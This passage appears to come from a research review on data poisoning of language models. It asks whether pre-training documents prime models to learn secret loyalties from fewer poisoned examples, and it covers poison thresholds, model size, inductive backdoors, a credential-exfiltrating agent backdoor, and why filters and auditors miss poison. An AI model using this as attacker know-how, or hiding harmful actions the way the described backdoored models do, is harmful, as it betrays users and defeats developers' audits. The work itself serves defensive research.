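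In that study, the controls were trained on ordinary pre-training text, so their documents differed from the other models' in style as well as subject. For a priming experiment, machine-written documents on an unrelated subject would be a closer match. The study also found that when every fine-tuning example clearly demonstrated certain rules, the controls learned those rules as fully as the models already trained on documents about them. Similarly, with too many poisoned examples, primed and control models would both learn the hidden behaviour fully and the experiment would miss any difference between them, so it needs to test several smaller counts.

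A fair comparison also needs several seeds, which are repeat runs with different random choices, such as the order of the data. In one of Hu and colleagues' set-ups, a single seed gave a success rate of 20.0%, while the average of three was 10.5%. At much lower doses, with only one seed each, a twentieth of the poison appeared to work better (1.4%) than the full amount (0.8%), which they attributed to noise. With five seeds, the soft-drink experiment would take 10 runs of document training and 70 of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one document-trained model five times would take less compute, but would not show how much results vary between runs of document training.

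For the audits, researchers should compare fine-tuning sets that produce equal success rather than sets with equal numbers of poisoned examples, which are identical for both groups and so equally easy to detect. If the controls need 200 poisoned examples to reach 80% success and the other group needs 80, auditors should receive those two sets along with clean sets, all unlabelled. A second series with milder examples would show whether the company documents also let an attacker be less explicit. Other auditors would examine the finished models without knowing which documents each had been trained on.

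| Claim | Would confirm it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack needs fewer poisoned examples | The half-success count is clearly lower after the company documents | The two half-success counts agree closely |
| The fine-tuning data is less noticeable | At equal success, auditors find the poison less often | At equal success, they find it at least as often |
| The finished model is harder to audit | At equal success, auditors find the behaviour less often | At equal success, they find it at least as often |

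If the half-success counts vary so much between seeds that they could hide a large reduction, the result is inconclusive. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a reduction would matter, for example a half. A clear negative result would still apply only to that behaviour and that quantity of documents. The runs with no poison are also essential. If those models already favour the company, the documents have planted the behaviour without help from fine-tuning, a stronger effect than priming.

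### Other explanations for a difference

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for more than 80% success rose from 20 to 90. An experimenter who used different learning rates for the two groups could mistake the resulting difference for priming. The position of the poison can have a similar effect. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poison at the very end had almost no effect because the last steps were so small.

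Differences in model size make separate studies hard to compare. With the same fraction of poisoned data, one of Hu and colleagues' backdoors succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 92.7% in one with 4 billion. If one study poisons a small model during pre-training and another poisons a large model during fine-tuning, the difference between their results is weak evidence about how the stages differ.

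Heavy training can also damage a model in general ways. In tests reported in Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (June 2026), many existing model organisms followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Some of them still scored well on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Models trained on synthetic documents also repeated them out of context. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2% mentioned names from the fictional documents, and in a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection with the question. An auditor could catch such a model because it keeps bringing up its training documents, but a more careful attacker might avoid this problem.

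Readers disputed how serious the damage was. A developer of some of the models said the team had trained them without reasoning, which probably explained why their reasoning was broken. Another reader argued that the drop in general knowledge was small and that a model trained to play an odd character will naturally follow instructions less well. Any such damage could make a model easier or harder to poison, so both groups need the same general tests.

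Poisoned models also need to be compared with models that had clean fine-tuning. On a test of easy science questions, Souly and colleagues' original model scored 95%, a poisoned version scored 75%, and a version with clean fine-tuning scored only 50%, so the poisoned version's drop is not evidence of damage from the poison. Scores fell partly because the models no longer gave the letter of their answer.

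Unequal exposure to the relevant material is easy to overlook when training sets have similar numbers of items. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one model on documents that encouraged compassion for animals and another on questions and answers with the same aim. The first scored 76.8% on a test of compassionate reasoning and the second 40.4%. Each had about 2,500 training items, but the documents were much longer, and the second model learned only from the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens. The first model therefore learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million.

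Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that this prevents them from crediting the format alone. Matching the tokens would take about 69,000 question-and-answer pairs, but then the number of examples would differ by a factor of 27. No experiment can match every unit at once, so the best option is to match examples in one comparison and tokens in another, then check whether the ranking stays the same. The two-group test of priming mostly avoids this problem because both groups read documents of the same length.

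### Many pre-training experiments in one run

The test would be most realistic if the documents went into pre-training, but pre-training a model many times is expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the cost by running ten experiments in a single training run. They inserted material for the experiments into 210 billion tokens of training data, changing 1.8% of it, and trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The results matched those of five earlier studies, including one on backdoors. General performance hardly changed. A model trained with the experimental material answered 55.15% of a set of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for one trained without it.

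The method works only if the experiments are independent, so that adding or removing others does not change the distribution of any one experiment's results. To check this beforehand, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly train a partly trained model on the data for each experiment in turn, and each time measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no interactions among their ten experiments, although the check was unsuitable for one of them. They did find interactions between standard tests. For example, training on the answers to an easy science test raised scores on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points.

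To study priming this way, researchers could invent twenty companies and add documents about ten of them, chosen at random, to the pre-training data. After pre-training, they would fine-tune a separate copy of the model to favour each company and compare the half-success counts. The ten companies without documents would serve as controls.

But documents about secretly loyal employees could teach the model about secret loyalty in general, which would make it easier to poison in favour of the control companies too. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of priming. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviours, and they recommend the method for small changes to the data. The method could measure the benefit of knowing about a particular principal, but measuring the benefit of knowing about loyalty would take separate runs. A single run also provides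 only one pre-training seed.

### Base rates in data audits

A filter's performance depends heavily on how much clean data surrounds the poison. Suppose a filter flags 99% of poisoned items (its recall) and 0.1% of clean items. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned.

| | Fine-tuning set | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Total items | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Poisoned items | 250 | 250 |
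| Poisoned items flagged | About 248 | About 248 |
| Clean items flagged | About 100 | About 1 million |
| Precision | About 71% | About 0.025% |
| Time to check them, at two minutes each | About 12 hours | About 33,000 hours |

To reach 71% precision in the web corpus, the filter could flag only about one clean document in ten million. A second filter with the same error rates would cut the million false positives to about a thousand if the two filters' errors were independent. In practice, both are likely to flag the same unusual but clean documents.

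Fewer poisoned examples also make a filter's flags less reliable. If priming cut the number of poisoned examples the attacker needed in the fine-tuning set from 250 to 25, the filter would flag about 25 poisoned examples along with the same 100 clean ones, and its precision would fall from 71% to about 20%.

Low precision matters less if a developer deletes everything the filter flags. At 99% recall, this would remove only 0.1% of the web corpus and leave two or three of the 250 poisoned documents. Recall then matters most, and 99% is optimistic for poison that looks like ordinary text. At 50% recall, 125 documents would survive. Hu and colleagues' more effective documents stated the link between trigger and behaviour in ordinary technical prose, which they argue gives filters little to detect. Documents that only describe a loyal employee could be even harder to detect, and a filter strict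 enough to remove them all would probably also delete a lot of harmless text, such as spy novels.

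## How many poisoned examples does each stage of training need?

Researchers have planted simple backdoors with about 250 poisoned documents in pre-training or a few dozen poisoned examples in fine-tuning, and adding clean data has usually made little difference to these numbers. Most of the evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who tested both stages. Later teams found behaviours that take many more examples. None of these teams added or removed pre-training documents about a relevant concept, so their counts are a baseline for the priming hypothesis but don't test it.

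### Pre-training

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text, and 0.1% of a huge corpus is more than an outsider could plausibly write.

To test the assumption, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

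The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. The output was visibly broken if adding the trigger raised its perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poison fraction fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

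These results put the threshold between 100 and 250 documents, but it could still differ between models within that range. If the smallest model needed 240 documents and the largest only 110, the attack would fail on both at 100 and succeed on both at 250. Measurements during training make such a large difference less likely, because in the runs with 500 documents, models of all sizes began to produce gibberish after reading similar numbers of poisoned documents.

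Souly and colleagues also tested the switch from English to German, which requires the model to keep writing sensibly. They took a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) from halfway through the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and continued pre-training it for 300 steps with between 0.1% and 5% of the samples poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even though their share varied fiftyfold.

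### Poisoning one model at three points in pre-training

Another experiment with Pythia comes closer to testing the priming hypothesis, because it varied how much the model had learned before it was poisoned. Pythia's full pre-training run took 143,000 batches of 1,024 samples. The team took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through (35,000 batches), halfway (71,000) and almost the end (142,000), then trained each on ten batches of only poisoned samples. Pythia's learning rate normally falls during training, so the team used the same low rate for all three.

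All three had learned the German backdoor well after four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned samples. When the team repeated the test with Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches was roughly the same, though the results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier. The formula that the team fitted to its Pythia results has no term for clean data:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^b)

The appendix describes b as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula matches the results only if b counts fully poisoned batches. The formula then gives a success rate of 48% after two batches, 76% after three and 90% after four.

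The last checkpoint needed no fewer poisoned examples than the first, even though it had trained on about four times as many tokens. This is evidence against the idea that more pre-training makes a model easier to poison simply because the model has learned more about language and the world.

However, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Four fully poisoned batches are only four updates. If a model needs about four updates regardless of how much it knows, the result would have been the same even for a model that could have learned from half as many samples per batch. Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. The last checkpoint may have had more useful knowledge but also been harder to change, like the small models in which Hernandez and colleagues observed ossification.

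The experiment does not compare models that have a relevant concept with models that lack it. All three checkpoints came from the same run on the same corpus, and after tens of billions of tokens, each had presumably been trained on some German. The later checkpoints had been trained on more text of every kind, whereas the priming hypothesis is about adding particular documents. Using a checkpoint from before the model was trained on any German would not solve the problem, because that model would also be worse at English.

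The result doesn't contradict Kwon, who never claimed that more pre-training helps an attacker regardless of its content. It may make his hypothesis easier to test. If the total amount of pre-training has little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed, a difference between models trained with and without the relevant documents is more likely to come from the documents' content.

The amount of pre-training does matter for some other kinds of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied random corruption instead of backdoors and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. Their results roughly followed the formula

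Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and ε is the share of corrupted data. Both C and a shifted as training went on, and both varied with model size. A general loss of quality is a different outcome from a backdoor, so this does not conflict with the Pythia result.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Each example appeared once, and the full set ranged from about 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team fitted the following formula, where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones:

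attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Solving it for β gives these counts:

| Total fine-tuning examples | Poisoned examples for 50% success | Poisoned examples for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 |

When the dataset grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples. The share of the data that must be poisoned therefore falls from 3% in the smallest set (30 examples) to 0.034% in the largest (34 examples).

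The team repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula fitted to these runs, (2/n)^(0.9^β), predicts only 32 to 37. Rounding probably explains the gap, because a coefficient of 0.94 also rounds to 0.9 and would give 54 to 63. The measured range is therefore safer to quote. Harmful compliance took more examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama, but the team could not tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

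The German backdoor is the only behaviour that the team planted at both stages. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned it from fewer than 100 examples, while the Pythia checkpoints took about 4,100. The training stage may not explain this roughly fortyfold gap, because the models, learning rates and data formats also differed, and the fully poisoned batches used samples inefficiently.

In one case, earlier training clearly changed the number of poisoned examples a model needed. The team kept the learning rate constant and put all the poisoned examples after the harmless ones in the Llama fine-tuning set. In a set of 10,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones failed there, but 100 worked. When the 20 came at the beginning, some of the backdoor survived the harmless training that followed. With a set of 1,000, which meant less harmless training beforehand, the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end. Harmless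 fine-tuning had made the model harder to poison, and the team had no good explanation for this. Kwon expects earlier training on relevant text to have the opposite effect. Both could be true, since the harmless examples had nothing to do with the backdoor.

Poisoned examples can also work without harmful answers. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger to harmful requests and answered each one with only a single word of agreement. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, when trained on more than about 50 of these examples, often agreed to new harmful requests and then answered them. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time, and the total number of training examples, from 1,000 to 10,000, made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly agreed and then stopped without answering.

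The Llama models must have learned enough to answer these requests before fine-tuning, because none of the fine-tuning examples contained a harmful answer. This resembles Kwon's idea, since the harmless-looking answers brought out something the models had learned earlier. But Tan and colleagues didn't compare them with a model that lacked this knowledge, so their experiment can't show how much the knowledge reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed.

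Reinforcement learning may follow the same pattern. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) covers training in which a program checks the model's answers. The attack altered only the prompts and needed about 200 poisoned samples, regardless of dataset size, to plant a backdoor that gets around safety training. None of these studies measured how many poisoned examples midtraining or preference training needs.

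### Do larger models need less poison?

The main early evidence that size matters comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 23 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples that included 25, 50, 75 or 100 poisoned ones. Each model went through its set five times. (The published version, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), counts 24 models.)

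The team targeted three behaviours: answering harmful requests, giving hostile answers about Joe Biden, and writing insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Only the last is a backdoor. They scored how far each model moved towards the target behaviour, then estimated the effect of model size by comparing models from the same series.

| Behaviour | Score scale | Effect of size after five passes | P-value |
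|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about a politician | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in a certain year | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The effect is the change in score per unit of the logarithm of the parameter count. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests but only 0.06 more on the code backdoor. The backdoor result could easily be chance, but it became significant when the team left out Gemma-2, the one series in which larger models seemed to learn less from the poison. That reversal may be due more to the smallest Gemma-2 model, which was unusually vulnerable, than to the larger ones.

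Bowen and colleagues measured how much each model learned from the same data, but not how little data would have been enough. Their scores also combine a model's willingness to give harmful answers with the quality of those answers, since specific and convincing answers score higher. A larger model could therefore score higher because it writes better answers, even if the poison made it no more willing than a smaller one. The effect of model size did not clearly weaken at lower poison fractions, but the lowest fraction they tested was 0.5%, far above the 0.00016% that was enough in Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model.

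Later results are mixed. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) poisoned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using 10 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones. They tried to make each model mention a chosen thing, such as a country or a year, whenever it did a certain task, such as writing a poem, so the task itself was the trigger. Across 864 combinations of model and attack, model size was almost unrelated to attack success once they controlled for other factors (a correlation of 0.05).

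The results look different within each family of models. The figures below are average success rates on the poem task.

| Family | Smaller to larger models | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 30%, 37%, 52%, 48% |
| Qwen-3 | 4B, 8B | 34%, 47% |
| Llama 3 | 3B, 8B | 42%, 44% |
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B | 38%, 36% |

Success mostly rises with model size, and Gemma-2 is again the exception. Pooling the families can hide such a trend because they start from different levels. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, though most of these families have only two models and the differences for Llama and Gemma-2 are small.

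Two other studies found that larger models were easier to poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tried to make models favour each of 30 public figures, using 10,000 training samples per figure. The attack worked for a larger share of the figures on a 27-billion-parameter model than on the 12-billion and 4-billion versions. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned the data used to train reasoning models, reports that attacks were more successful on larger models. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found about the same threshold at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues found that model size had no visible effect on attacks that made models output gibberish.

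Larger models often seem to learn more from the same poisoned fine-tuning data, though how much more depends on the behaviour and the model family. There is less evidence that larger models need fewer examples to learn a simple backdoor.

### Does size stand in for richer concepts?

Larger models usually know more, but they also differ in other ways, so the size effect is not clear evidence for the priming hypothesis. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example in general, or that fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily, but they tested neither explanation.

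Larger models might need fewer poisoned examples because they learn faster in general or because they know more about the subject. Researchers could test these explanations by training small and large models to favour either a famous soft-drink company or an invented one. If larger models learn faster in general, they should need fewer examples than small models for both companies. If their advantage comes from knowing more about the company, it should be much bigger for the famous one. Researchers would need to measure how many examples each model needs to learn the behaviour, because testing the models at only one number of examples doesn't separate how fast they learn from how strong the behaviour can become.

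The gibberish experiments fit the knowledge explanation slightly better, because world knowledge doesn't help a model produce random tokens and larger models had no visible advantage in these experiments. But the models learned the backdoor while still learning language, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning.

Some results suggest that the target also matters, separately from size. In *PoisonForge*, attacks using a fixed word tended to succeed more often when the word was more common on the web. The paper tested only four such words, ranging from "birds" to a singer's name, so the effect of frequency is hard to separate from the effects of their other differences. In *Phantom Transfer*, attacks tended to work better for public figures whom the model already admired. Admiration involves a tendency as well as knowledge, so a model that already has it might need fewer poisoned examples,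 even if knowing the concept alone would not reduce the number.

### Do more complex behaviours need more examples?

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples, and suggested testing harmful actions by AI agents, for example. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested one such action in fine-tuning. Their model, Qwen3-4B, carried out software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date reached a chosen year, it also sent the user's login details to an attacker, without mentioning this in its reply.

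In 161 runs, the team varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. It counted a backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up 49% of the set, and success became common only at about 1,000. The poison fraction did not predict the outcome.

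Near the threshold, the random seed strongly affected the result. Four runs with identical data but different seeds ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost the same.

Clean data did affect how well hidden the backdoor was. When at most half of the examples were poisoned, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when most were poisoned. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor and enough clean ones to stop the model from misbehaving without the trigger. Extra clean data cannot replace poisoned examples, however, since Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was needed in the experiments where clean data strengthened a backdoor.

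A threshold of 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples is more than ten times what Souly and colleagues needed for harmful compliance in Llama. The difference may be due to the trigger rather than the complexity of the response, which was always the same harmful command. Poisoned and clean versions of each conversation had the same request and differed only in a date, which may be harder for a model to detect than a distinctive phrase. Bowen and colleagues' code backdoor also depended on a year, and most of the GPT models they fine-tuned did not learn it from up to 100 poisoned examples.

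Still, an abstract trigger doesn't always need many examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger and reached an average success rate of about 91% with 90 poisoned samples. Its tasks included sorting news stories by topic, which takes a much shorter and simpler response than a series of commands.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and Sun and colleagues provide several. They found that longer outputs were harder to poison. With 10 poisoned examples that each mentioned their target once, the average success rate was 34% when the model had to write about 100 words, 26% at 500 words and 11% at 1,000. They also compared a fixed target, such as one particular year, with a category, such as any year within a range. For a category, the model has to learn a rule instead of a word. The rates below are for examples that mentioned the target five times.

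| Kind of target | One fixed word or name | Any member of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| Person | 50.4% | 12.7% |

The broader behaviour was easier to plant with years than with people's names. The poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models used an average of 39. With people, the models mostly repeated two or three names from the examples. Sun and colleagues point out that years, unlike names, form a small and clearly defined set.

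This matters for the priming hypothesis because it suggests that a rule's complexity depends partly on the model. A rule that takes many words to describe may take few examples to learn if the model already has a concept that fits it. For instance, a model that knows a company well might quickly learn "favour whatever benefits this company", while a model that doesn't might have to learn it as a long list of unrelated cases. The experiment did not change what the models knew about years or names, so it makes this idea plausible but does not test it.

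Loyalties probably take more examples than any of these backdoors. Lamerton and Roger's model learned a fixed trigger from fewer than 1,000 samples, but a narrow secret loyalty took far more data. Nobody has measured how many examples a broad loyalty takes.

### Which counts can be compared?

The training method can matter as much as the behaviour. Many of these studies used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With the same 10 poisoned examples, Sun and colleagues found an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They used a lower learning rate for the full training, which may explain part of the gap. If the training method can change results this much, the number of examples needed for a behaviour in one study is a poor guide to the number needed in another.

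In the table, rows with the same letter come from the same experiment and can be compared with each other. A dash means the row has no close match. Bowen and colleagues reported scores instead of success rates, so their results are not included.

| Stage | Behaviour | Model | Poison | Success | Source | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Gibberish | 600M to 13B parameters | 100 documents | Failed | Souly and colleagues | A |
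| Pre-training | Gibberish | 600M | 250 documents, 0.0035% of tokens | Perplexity rose by over 200 | Souly and colleagues | A |
| Pre-training | Gibberish | 13B | 250 documents, 0.00016% of tokens | Perplexity rose by over 200 | Souly and colleagues | A |
| Pre-training, a quarter complete | Switch to German | Pythia-6.9B | About 4,100 samples | High | Souly and colleagues | B |
| Pre-training, almost complete | Switch to German | Pythia-6.9B | About 4,100 samples | High | Souly and colleagues | B |
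| Fine-tuning | Switch to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 examples | Over 80% | Souly and colleagues | – |
| Fine-tuning | Harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30 to 34 examples, from the formula | 80% | Souly and colleagues | – |
| Fine-tuning | Harmful compliance, learned from one-word answers | Llama, 1B | About 50 examples | Up to about 80% | Tan and colleagues | C |
| Fine-tuning | Harmful compliance, learned from one-word answers | Llama, 8B | About 50 examples | Up to about 80% | Tan and colleagues | C |
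| Fine-tuning | Mentioning a chosen target in poems | Qwen-2, 3B | 10 examples, about 1% | 30% on average | Sun and colleagues | D |
| Fine-tuning | Mentioning a chosen target in poems | Qwen-2, 32B | 10 examples, about 1% | 48% on average | Sun and colleagues | D |
| Fine-tuning | Hidden harmful command | Qwen3-4B | Fewer than 750 examples | Never reached 90% | Pallakonda and colleagues | E |
| Fine-tuning | Hidden harmful command | Qwen3-4B | About 1,000 examples or more | Often at least 90% | Pallakonda and colleagues | E |
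| Reinforcement learning | Getting around safety training | Language models trained on checkable tasks | About 200 samples | Backdoor planted | *Backdoors in RLVR* | – |

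## What happens when the model already knows the relevant concept, or has never met it?

The poison counts so far come from models whose background knowledge nobody had deliberately changed. Two other lines of research give more evidence of how much that knowledge matters. One team got models to adopt a character they already knew from pre-training, using fine-tuning data that contained only faint hints of it. Another team removed a subject from the pre-training data and measured how well the resulting models resisted later attempts to teach it.

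### A persona from a list of birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since fallen out of use. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention.

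For comparison, Clarke and colleagues used lists of bird names that are still current. One list has 171 names from Audubon's book, and another has modern names that a language model generated. The first is the more informative control because it keeps the author and subject the same and removes only the archaic vocabulary.

The test questions covered topics such as diseases, banking and the inventions most likely to change daily life. None of the bird examples covers these topics, so the old-fashioned views must have come from pre-training, where outdated bird names presumably appear in the same kinds of books as outdated medicine. A model pre-trained on no text from the period could learn all 208 names and still give modern answers.

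A second experiment used 90 questions and answers about the life and tastes of a 20th-century dictator. Each answer was harmless and would fit many other people. A model fine-tuned on these examples took on his persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In another version, the team added a trigger to the 90 examples and mixed in 3,000 harmless ones that the model had written itself. The poisoned examples then made up about 3% of the data, and the persona appeared only when the trigger was present.

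The earlier Bayesian illustration helps explain how harmless facts can add up. If each fact fits one person in ten, it multiplies the odds on the right person by about ten. Starting from one person among eight billion, eleven independent facts would raise the probability above 90%. Real facts about a person overlap, so it would take more. As with the ginger drinks, the hints work only on a model that knows whom they describe.

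The paper also introduces inductive backdoors, in which the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour instead of memorising them from examples. One experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which a robot is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. The team trained a model only on the protector's benevolent goals. When told it was the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the killer's goals. An auditor could read the whole fine-tuning set without finding anything harmful, because the link between the year and the killer is in the model's knowledge of the films.

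These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning data can be inconspicuous when it points to something the model already learned in pre-training. They are weaker evidence about planted documents, because models learned about the dictator and the films from a vast amount of ordinary text, and an attacker who invents a character would have to supply all the text about that character.

### How well does the model have to know the character?

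Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) offer a rough comparison of famous and obscure characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt with up to 32 biographical facts about an unnamed person, then asked the model for its name, birthplace, era and other details. Averaged over 15 personas, the model answered in character 0% of the time after two facts, 25% after ten and 50% after 32. The rate reached 80% to 100% for more famous characters but was 0% for more obscure ones.

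This fits the idea that the facts work only if the model can recognise whom they describe. But facts in a prompt do not change the weights, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning. In addition, five of the 15 personas were unnamed types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, with no particular identity for the model to recover.

A persona that is easy to bring out may also be shallow. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 300 answers in each character's voice, and it then identified as the character 98% of the time. But when someone challenged a false belief that the character would have held, the model stood by it only 14% of the time. Longer character training, which included preference training and self-descriptions, raised this to 62%. The team suggests that the short fine-tuning only points the model at a character it already contains. An attacker who wants a loyalty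 to hold up under questioning may therefore need more fine-tuning data than the persona experiments imply.

A model can have detailed knowledge of a character without reliably using it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 with prompts containing 90 to 102 facts about each of six historical figures. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the 32-billion-parameter version could name the dictator about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on further questions about him, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next, even though its scores on common tests stayed stable.

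The effects of fine-tuning varied just as much. After training on the same insecure code, some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly less likely. A difference between one primed checkpoint and one control could therefore come from this variation rather than from priming, so a fair test needs several of each.

### Why was the effect weaker in open-weight models?

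Betley and colleagues found a much weaker bird-name effect in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that, after training on 600 archaic examples alone, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it gave 19th-century answers at most 10% of the time. The true rate may be lower because the AI judge was lenient. In a blind check of 220 answers from related runs that the judge had counted as 19th-century, the main human rater found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

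Qwen3-8B took on the persona readily once Clarke and colleagues mixed in bird names that are still current, so it must have known enough about the period, even though smaller models may know less about it. The archaic names alone had failed to bring that knowledge out.

Training settings may also matter. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a persona appears on the subject of the fine-tuning data with how often it appears on other subjects. After a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the two rates fell close to a straight line, and the same line fit Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. If bird names follow the same pattern, a weak persona could just mean that the model learned the bird task weakly.

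How far a behaviour spreads also depends on which layers are fine-tuned. When the team fine-tuned only the later layers of a model, unsafe behaviour stayed strong on the training subject but spread less to others. A persona's failure to appear is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Changing the model's knowledge directly is a better test.

### Removing a subject from pre-training

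O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for defensive reasons. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo the safety measures that developers add after pre-training. The team wanted to know whether a model pre-trained without text on a hazardous scientific subject would be harder to fine-tune into an expert on it.

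They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. One model trained on the full data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of telltale terms, which was about 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A milder version used a trained classifier to keep harmless midtraining documents that the list had flagged, so only about 5% of the midtraining documents were removed. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

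The main measure was a public set of multiple-choice questions. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question. On a second version, which did not show the options side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

To attack the models, the team fine-tuned them on 24,453 documents about the removed subject, going through the documents twice for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and the team puts their resistance at more than ten times that of the best existing safeguards. The main safeguard used for comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes text on the subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia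 articles was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, so that figure is not the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge. The team notes that 10,000 steps takes little computing, about 17 hours on two modern chips. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the dataset and questions they used had cost others more than $200,000 to make.

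Other results in the paper matter more for hidden behaviours. The filtered models could answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web might likewise look up a company it had never read about, which would give an attacker less reason to plant documents about it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. A secret loyalty involves both knowledge and a tendency. If they are right, removing text about a soft-drink company could make a loyalty to it harder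 to add, but removing text about disloyal employees might make no difference.

### How expensive is missing knowledge?

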